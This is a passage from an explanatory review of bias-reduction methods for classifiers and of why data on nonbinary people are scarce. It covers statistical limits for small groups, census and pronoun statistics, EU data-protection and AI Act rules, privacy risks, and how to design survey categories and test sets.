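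On the tweets, the score was 0.52 without bias reduction. With predicted gender, the best method raised it to 0.733, a large improvement but still too low to meet the 0.8 rule. With true gender, a different method reached 0.939. The researchers recommend using predicted labels only if the predictor is at least 75 percent accurate.

The researchers rightly limit this advice to attributes with two values. If 1 percent of people are nonbinary, a predictor that is right about every woman and man and wrong about every nonbinary person is 99 percent accurate and would easily pass the 75 percent test. In the simulations, errors moved people between two labeled groups, whereas here nonbinary people would have no label. For attributes with more values, the researchers suggest choosing ones with very few categories or combining categories, but combining them could again merge nonbinary people with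 another group.

### A method for any number of groups

Shkabrii, Beer and colleagues (2026), in *FAIRSPLIT*, propose a method that accepts any number of groups. It divides the numbers in a model's internal vector into two parts. The classifier receives only the first part, which should be independent of the sensitive attribute, while the second holds information about that attribute. The model learns during training which numbers belong in each part.

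To measure dependence, the method uses the Hilbert-Schmidt Independence Criterion (HSIC), a statistic that works for any number of groups. The researchers prove a limit on the largest demographic parity gap between any two groups, measured in the classifier's average raw scores:

largest gap ≤ c × B × √(K × d) × √HSIC, where c ≤ √2 / p

Here K is the number of possible predictions, d is how many numbers the classifier uses, B is the largest weight in its final layer, and p is the smallest group's share of the data. For two groups of equal size, c is at most 2.8. If the smallest group makes up 1 percent of the data, c can be as high as 141, so the guarantee may be too loose to be useful.

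Small groups also contribute little to the quantity that training reduces, so a method can accept a third group and still do little to reduce that group's difference from the others. In the version of HSIC used in the proof, each group contributes its squared share of the data times the squared distance between its average vector and the overall average. A given distance between the average vectors of two equal halves of the data therefore counts about 640 times as much as the same distance between a 1 percent group and everyone else.

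Shkabrii and colleagues tested the method on face photos with three racial groups and on criminal justice data with four combinations of gender and age, the smallest of which made up 5 percent. The largest demographic parity gap fell from 27.9 to 12.6 points on the photos and from 35.2 to 16.8 on the criminal justice data. The equal opportunity gap fell from 29.1 to 14.9 points on the photos but only from 24.9 to 23.8 on the criminal justice data, well within the variation between runs. These results cover more than two groups, but gender was male or female in every experiment, and none of the data were text.

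The method also needs group labels for training, and wrong labels did more harm than missing ones. On photos of celebrities, the method reduced the gap between women and men from 52.8 points to 18.3. The gap was 28.0 points when 30 percent of the labels were missing, and the whole improvement disappeared when 30 percent were wrong. Leaving an uncertain gender blank may therefore be safer than guessing, although the method does not specifically protect a group whose labels are all blank.

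### Binary results as a baseline

Researchers often defend a two-gender experiment as a first step. Pruksachatkun and colleagues used gender pairs from earlier work as "an anchor" for their analysis and planned to develop methods for other genders and sexual orientations later. There are good reasons to start with two genders. A gap between women and men matters in itself, and large datasets with two labels let researchers compare methods precisely. They can also rule out methods that fail in this easier setting, since those are poor candidates for harder cases.

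Whether a method can be extended to more groups depends on how it uses the two genders. Instance weighting and HSIC take a list of groups, and a longer list requires no new theory. HardDebias needs new directions, word swapping needs new words, and training a separate classifier for each group requires enough texts from each. Of the seven older methods that Shkabrii and colleagues compared with theirs, five accept only two groups. The other two should work with more, but the original papers did not test this.

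The defense would be much stronger if researchers showed that methods that reduce bias for women and men usually reduce it for nonbinary people too. They could train several methods with two labels and test each one on texts by or about nonbinary people, then add the third group to the training labels and test again. If training with two labels already reduced bias for nonbinary people, the binary results would be a useful guide. If bias fell only after the third label was added, the method could be extended to nonbinary people, but its binary results would not have shown any benefit for them.

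Such a test does not need a huge dataset, because the same texts can go through the classifier before and after bias reduction. Suppose that, out of 250 biographies of nonbinary surgeons, the classifier correctly identifies 30 after bias reduction that it missed before, and misses 12 that it had identified. The true positive rate rises by 18 out of 250, or 7.2 percentage points, with a 95 percent interval from about 2 to 12 points. Reporting this would take only one rate per group before bias reduction and one after. Pruksachatkun and colleagues must have calculated such rates for the comments tagged as transgender and non-binary, since their totals are sums over the groups, but they published only the totals.

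## Why data with more than two gender values are scarce

Researchers who use two gender values usually explain that the available datasets have no others. Data with more values are scarce partly because nonbinary people are a small share of the population. Official surveys, privacy law, the risks of disclosure and disagreement about categories also affect how much data exist.

### Population shares and official statistics

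Canada's 2021 census asked for each person's sex at birth and, separately, their gender, with space for an answer other than male or female. Statistics Canada counted 41,355 nonbinary people among about 30.5 million people aged 15 and older in private households, or 0.14 percent. Another 59,460 were transgender women or men.

At that rate, a random sample of 10,000 people would include about 14 who are nonbinary. If Bias in Bios had the same share, about 530 of its biographies would describe nonbinary people, including 18 surgeons and two rappers. Researchers would have to draw about 180,000 surgeons' biographies at random to find the 246 nonbinary surgeons needed for a 5-point margin of error.

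Many of the published census tables do not show nonbinary people separately. Where the numbers are too small to protect people's privacy, Statistics Canada distributes nonbinary people between two categories, "Men+" and "Women+", with the plus sign marking the merging. Because so few people are nonbinary, data on "Men+" very closely approximate data on men but contain almost no information about nonbinary people.

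In the United States, an executive order of January 20, 2025 required federal agencies to offer only "male" and "female" on forms that ask for sex, and not to ask about gender identity. Agencies then began removing gender-identity questions from surveys, including the National Crime Victimization Survey. Even if a later government restores the questions, the data for the years in between will be missing. Without official population shares, researchers also can't easily tell whether a dataset has too few nonbinary people.

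### Pronouns in training text

Researchers who cannot ask people about their gender can search for pronouns instead. Dev and colleagues counted pronouns in the English Wikipedia of March 2021, which has 4.5 billion tokens (words and parts of words). Hossain and colleagues did the same for three collections of text used to train language models:

| Pronoun | Wikipedia | C4 | OpenWebText | The Pile |
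|---|---|---|---|---|
| he | 15 million | 552.7 million | 15.8 million | 161.9 million |
| she | 4.8 million | 348.0 million | 5.5 million | 68.0 million |
| they | 4.9 million | 769.3 million | 13.5 million | 180.4 million |
| xe | 4,500 | 2.5 million | 2,300 | 133,400 |
| ze | 7,400 | 1.8 million | 3,300 | 177,200 |

The last three columns supposedly give the number of documents containing each pronoun. But OpenWebText has only about 8 million documents, so Hossain and colleagues probably added up separate counts for "he", "him", "his" and so on. The ratios within a column are more useful than the totals. "He" is about 220 times as common as "xe" in C4, 3,300 times as common in Wikipedia and 6,900 times as common in OpenWebText.

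Even these ratios make neopronouns look more common than they are. Dev and colleagues found that "Xe" in Wikipedia is mostly the name of an organization and "ze" mostly a Polish word. The neopronoun "co" has 172 million hits in C4, about half as many as "she", but "CO" is also the abbreviation for Colorado. Counts of "they" have a similar problem, since most uses are plural.

Singular "they" is hard to find automatically. Dev and colleagues trained two versions of BERT to guess whether a hidden pronoun was singular or plural. One was trained on examples of "he" and plural "they", the other on examples of singular and plural "they". On new sentences with plural "they", the first was right 83.3 percent of the time and the second only 67.7 percent. A current model could probably do much better than BERT, which dates from 2018, but singular "they" alone does not show that someone is nonbinary.

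Rare pronouns also cause problems inside language models. Before a model processes text, a program called a tokenizer cuts it into pieces, keeping common words whole and splitting rare ones. *Learning from the Outliers* (Ovalle, 2024) linked this splitting to errors with neopronouns. When the tokenizer kept neopronouns whole, small models used them more consistently.

Larger models have mostly overcome this problem, at least in simple tests. In 2025, GPT-4o used neopronouns almost perfectly when the prompt stated them. The shortage of text now probably makes it harder to test models on real writing than to teach them neopronouns.

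### European law on gender data

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts the collection of gender data but does not ban it. Anyone who processes personal data needs a legal ground, such as the person's consent, a contract or a legitimate interest. They must also limit the data to what the stated purpose requires, a principle called data minimisation.

Stricter rules apply to "special categories" of data, which include ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation. Grazioso and colleagues point out that sex is not one of them. The list doesn't name gender identity either. However, a record that someone is transgender may reveal information about that person's health, and the stricter rules would then probably apply. This legal uncertainty discourages data collection. Andrus and Villeneuve report in *Demographic-Reliant Algorithmic Fairness* (2022) that most corporate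 legal teams advise against collecting sensitive demographic data unless the law requires it. Companies may also fear liability if the data reveal discrimination they then fail to fix.

In January 2025 the EU's highest court ruled on a case about mandatory titles (C-394/23). The French rail company SNCF Connect made online customers choose "Monsieur" or "Madame" (Court of Justice of the European Union, *GDPR and rail transport*, press release, 2025). The association Mousse complained to the French data protection authority, which rejected the complaint in 2021. Mousse then took the case to France's Council of State, which referred the question to the EU court.

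The court considered two legal grounds for collecting titles in order to personalize commercial messages:

- **Contract.** The title has to be objectively indispensable for the rail contract, and it does not appear to be, because the company could address customers in generic, inclusive terms.
- **Legitimate interest.** This ground fails if the company did not tell customers about the interest when it collected the data, if it processes more than is strictly necessary, or if the customers' rights outweigh the interest. The court mentioned the risk of discrimination on grounds of gender identity as a reason why they might.

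The final decision in the dispute belonged to the French court.

The ruling does not prohibit a voluntary question about gender for a fairness test. A company needs to know customers' gender to compare groups, but not to sell a train ticket. The ruling does make it harder to collect gender routinely and look for a use later. Research on nonbinary people loses little if companies drop mandatory titles, since a field with only "Mr" and "Ms" gives every nonbinary customer an unsuitable label.

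### Bias checks under the AI Act

A separate rule in the EU's AI Act originally allowed providers of high-risk AI systems to process special categories of data for bias checks in exceptional cases. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), in force since July 27, 2026, extends this permission to other AI systems and models and to the organizations that use them. Its recitals call bias detection and correction "a substantial public interest", a phrase that links the permission to an exception in the GDPR.

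The official text from the Council of the European Union (2026) replaces the old Article 10(5) with a new Article 4a. The processing has to be strictly necessary, and it must meet six conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not be sufficient.
2. Technical limits on re-use and modern security measures protect the data.
3. Only authorized people have access, and the organization documents that access.
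4. No other party receives the data or can access them.
5. The organization deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period has ended, whichever comes first.
6. Its records explain why it needed these data and why others would not do.

These conditions are close to those the EU's data protection authorities recommended in January 2026. According to the National Law Review, the authorities said such processing should still be allowed only when strictly necessary, with a clearly limited scope and robust safeguards.

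Article 4a could help a company test its own recruitment software, but it will not lead to public datasets. The fourth condition prevents the company from sharing the special-category data with university researchers, and the fifth prevents it from keeping the data as a permanent benchmark. The company might still be able to pool results with others by exchanging only group averages, but the average for a group of one or two people could reveal an individual's result.

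For most AI systems, the permission does not come with a duty to check for bias, but providers of high-risk systems do have one. Grazioso and colleagues say this duty will apply from December 2, 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the AI Act, and that neither the GDPR nor the AI Act specifies how to measure bias. A provider could therefore apparently check for bias using two gender groups, unless technical standards or discrimination law require more.

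### Identification and disclosure

A rare label can identify a person even if the dataset contains no names. Suppose a researcher publishes 10,000 records that list each person's occupation and gender. Fourteen of the people are nonbinary, spread at random over 28 equally common occupations. On average, about nine of the 14 will be the only nonbinary person in their occupation. Anyone who knows that a particular nonbinary architect is in the data can probably find that person's record. A woman in the same dataset shares her gender and occupation with about 180 others.

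Text is especially hard to anonymize because searching for a single sentence may lead to the original page and its author. Published results can also identify someone. If a company reports that its software rejected all nonbinary applicants for a job and there was only one, colleagues may know who it was.

Andrus and Villeneuve describe several reasons why people may decline to disclose such information. It can be used to discriminate against them, and organizations may use it in ways they never agreed to. The US government, for example, developed a tool called PATTERN to predict which prisoners would reoffend and to guide programs for them. In 2020, during the pandemic, the Bureau of Prisons was told to use it to help choose prisoners for home confinement. Andrus and Villeneuve also cite the dating app Grindr, where far fewer users shared their HIV status after learning that the app had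 passed this information to analytics firms.

Nonbinary people may also give different answers in different settings. Dev and colleagues note that someone who is not publicly out may accept "she" at work and use "they" elsewhere. An employer's records and an anonymous survey could then classify the same person differently.

Refusals to disclose gender reduce the sample and can also bias it. Suppose a classifier finds 60 percent of the nonbinary applicants who disclose their gender and 80 percent of those who do not, perhaps because it reacts to openly nonbinary wording. If 40 percent disclose it, the true positive rate for all nonbinary applicants is 0.4 × 60 + 0.6 × 80 = 72 percent, but the researchers will measure 60 percent. A larger sample will not correct this, because it too will contain only people who disclose. The 60 percent is still useful if the researchers describe it as the rate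 for openly nonbinary applicants.

### A survey of nonbinary people

Dev and colleagues asked nonbinary people which harms they expect from language technology. They used social media and mailing lists at universities and organizations to recruit people familiar with AI. The survey was anonymous and unpaid, and every question was optional.

Nineteen people responded. Sixteen use "they", five use "she", three use "he" and one uses "xe"; six use more than one set of pronouns. Searching text for "they" would miss some of them, and searching for "she" or "he" would find some but label them women or men. Eight respondents were researchers and six were software engineers. All but two were white, and none were Black, Indigenous or Latinx.

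The respondents tried out demonstrations of language software and described possible harms. For each of three tasks, at least 84 percent could think of undesirable outcomes for nonbinary people:

- **Recognizing names.** The software may fail to recognize an unusual chosen name, such as one with a single letter. A résumé scanner that relies on it could then discard an application for lacking a name.
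- **Coreference resolution.** The software may link "they" to a group instead of a person. A program that counts how often a text mentions someone could undercount a person who uses "xe".
- **Machine translation.** The software may choose "he" or "she" according to a stereotype when the original language does not mark gender. Respondents considered the harms most severe for this task.

They also wrote that the data are poor because internet text seldom mentions nonbinary people and is often negative when it does. Annotators may also not recognize nonbinary identities, and developers may discard the few examples as "outliers", so some of the shortage arises after collection.

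The survey is good evidence that nonbinary people foresee harms that a comparison of women and men would miss. It cannot show how common those harms are, because the sample is tiny and far from representative, and the questions were about possible harms. Dev and colleagues mainly wanted to test the survey design, and they acknowledge that the sample severely limits their conclusions.

### Which categories to offer

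A researcher who decides to ask about gender has to choose the possible answers. The respondents in Dev and colleagues' survey could select as many as they liked from a long list:

| Answer | People who selected it, out of 19 |
|---|---|
| Non-binary | 14 |
| Genderqueer | 6 |
| Agender | 6 |
| Gender non-conforming | 4 |
| Questioning | 4 |
| Woman | 3 |
| Man | 2 |
| Genderfluid | 1 |
| Demi-boy (written in) | 1 |

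The 19 people gave 41 answers, and five of the people did not select "Non-binary", although the survey was for nonbinary people. A survey with other questions would produce quite different data about the same people.

A single third category puts all 19 people in one group, provided they accept the label. This gives the most precise estimate, which matters when the group is so small, but it hides differences within the group, such as those between people who use "they" and people who use neopronouns.

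Several mutually exclusive categories could show such differences in a large dataset, but with 19 people, some groups would have only one or two members. People who consider themselves both agender and genderqueer would also have to pick one, and two people with the same identities might choose differently.

**Select-all answers** let people describe themselves more accurately, but they produce overlapping groups. The three people who selected "Woman" could count as women, as nonbinary people or as both. Researchers can compare everyone who gave a certain answer with everyone who did not, or they can define separate groups by a rule, such as counting anyone who selects an answer other than "Woman" or "Man" as nonbinary. They should publish the rule because it affects the result.

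A separate question can record whether respondents are transgender, which their gender category does not show. Of the 19 respondents, 12 said they were trans, two said they were not, four were questioning and one did not want to answer. Researchers therefore cannot infer transgender status from a nonbinary label. In a single list of "woman", "man", "nonbinary" and "transgender", a transgender woman belongs in two categories. Asking about gender and transgender status separately avoids this overlap and lets researchers compare transgender women with other women. Canada's census collects much the same information by asking for sex at birth and gender, though people may not want to reveal their sex at birth either.

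### The dispute over fixed categories

Dev and colleagues object to treating all nonbinary people as a single third category. An agender person has no gender, while a genderfluid person's gender changes, and the two may have little in common except that neither is simply a woman or a man. Dev and colleagues argue that adding more categories would solve only part of the problem, because gender can change and any fixed set of categories will marginalize someone. Andrus and Villeneuve report a similar argument from critical data scholars, who regard queer and trans identities as inherently fluid and dependent on context. A dataset that records gender only once represents such identities poorly.

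Calado (2025), in *Some Myths About Bias*, draws on queer studies to criticize binary thinking in general, not only the use of two gender labels. In this view, a binary presents two terms as symmetrical opposites, which hides the difference in power between them and excludes whatever fits neither. Calado finds this assumption of symmetry in methods that swap gendered words, such as "bachelor" and "spinster", even though only "spinster" is an insult. A single bias score also does not show whether the problem is a stereotype, an insult or a lack of representation.

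This criticism would also apply to many tests with three genders. A researcher who replaces "she" with "they" and expects the same score assumes that the words are interchangeable, though "they" may be plural. Calado does not recommend abandoning the binary, but suggests using it in ways that mix stereotypes, for example by training models on phrases such as "the pretty doctor". The paper does not explicitly discuss nonbinary identities, so it gives little guidance on which categories a survey should offer.

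The main reply is that unequal treatment of a group is very hard to detect without some way of identifying its members. Andrus and Villeneuve, who are critical of demographic categories, give an example from the COVID-19 pandemic. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention asked for data on patients' race, but state and local authorities often omitted it. This largely hid how vulnerable Black, Indigenous and Latinx communities were until the data improved. Removing demographic data from a system also does not make the system fair, since other information can stand in for the removed data.

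Dev and colleagues accept part of this reply. They doubt that models should represent gender in discrete units, but they want developers to report how well language technology works for nonbinary people. Developers can hardly report this without deciding whom to count as nonbinary.

Much of the disagreement depends on the category's purpose. A fairness test needs a label that matches how unequal treatment might occur, but it doesn't need a complete theory of gender. If a résumé filter reacts to pronouns, the relevant group is applicants who state "they" or a neopronoun, whatever their gender. If people misjudge someone's gender by appearance, perceived gender matters more than self-description. Andrus and Villeneuve make the same point about race, where a person's own answer and an observer's impression may reveal different kinds of discrimination.

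In surveys, detailed gender answers seem better than a single third option, because researchers can merge them later but cannot recover detail they never collected. Detailed answers carry a greater privacy risk, however, since "agender" combined with an occupation and a city identifies someone much more easily than "nonbinary" does. A reasonable compromise is to collect detailed answers only where researchers can protect them, and to publish broader groups along with the rule used to form them.

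Developers can also find some problems without data from large groups. Andrus and Villeneuve recommend interviews and other small-scale research alongside statistics. If several nonbinary applicants report that a form rejects their names, developers can reproduce and fix the error without estimating how often it occurs.

### What better data could establish

There are three main ways to get more data, and they answer different questions:

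| Source | What it can establish | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Self-report with consent | How a system treats the people who took part | How it treats people who declined |
| Test sets built with the community | How it responds to wording that nonbinary people recognize as realistic | How often that wording occurs, and average rates for nonbinary people |
| Synthetic text | Whether changing a pronoun or identity word changes the result | Whether real texts by or about nonbinary people get the same result |

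**Self-report** is the only one of the three that lets a test directly measure a true positive rate for nonbinary people rather than for sentences about them. Andrus and Villeneuve consider it probably the most accurate way to label people, but also the most likely to leave gaps. They want organizations to specify a clear and limited use for the data, later tell participants how it was used, and ask whether they still agree. This might persuade more people to take part, but the samples needed would still be very large. If nonbinary people were as rare among surgeons as in the Canadian population, and half of them declined, finding 246 who agreed would require a random sample of about 360,000 surgeons. Recruiting through nonbinary organizations would cost far less, but their members may differ from other nonbinary people.

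**Community-built test sets** need fewer participants. Ovalle's TANGO is based on Nonbinary Wiki, an online encyclopedia about nonbinary people and topics. One part has 2,400 prompts that test whether a model continues a text with the right pronouns. For another part, Ovalle took the first description of each person's gender from the introduction to their wiki article and turned it into a template. Filling these templates with different names and identities produced about 1.4 million prompts, which test whether a model responds with toxic text when someone's gender comes up.

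Ovalle involved transgender and nonbinary people in building and evaluating datasets, and found that models with safety training could still produce harmful bias that standard tests missed. A review of 15 leading language models found that all had been tested for binary gender bias, but few had tests that covered other genders.

Many of the 1.4 million prompts share a template, so they are not independent pieces of evidence. Dev and colleagues also found that the source wiki's articles are mostly short biographies with little variety in sentence structure, and that Western cultures dominate. A model could do well on TANGO and still have trouble with a nonbinary person's job application or medical notes.

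Synthetic text is the cheapest option and poses the least risk to privacy. Researchers can swap the pronouns in a biography and see whether the result changes. The new wording has to indicate a specific gender, since "sibling" could refer to a person of any gender.

The EU rule requires companies to consider synthetic and anonymised data before they process special categories of data for a bias check. That order makes sense for research too. If replacing "she" with "they" makes a classifier fail to identify someone as a surgeon, developers can fix the problem before asking anyone to disclose their gender. If the replacement makes no difference, developers still need texts from real people to find out whether the classifier works equally well for nonbinary surgeons.
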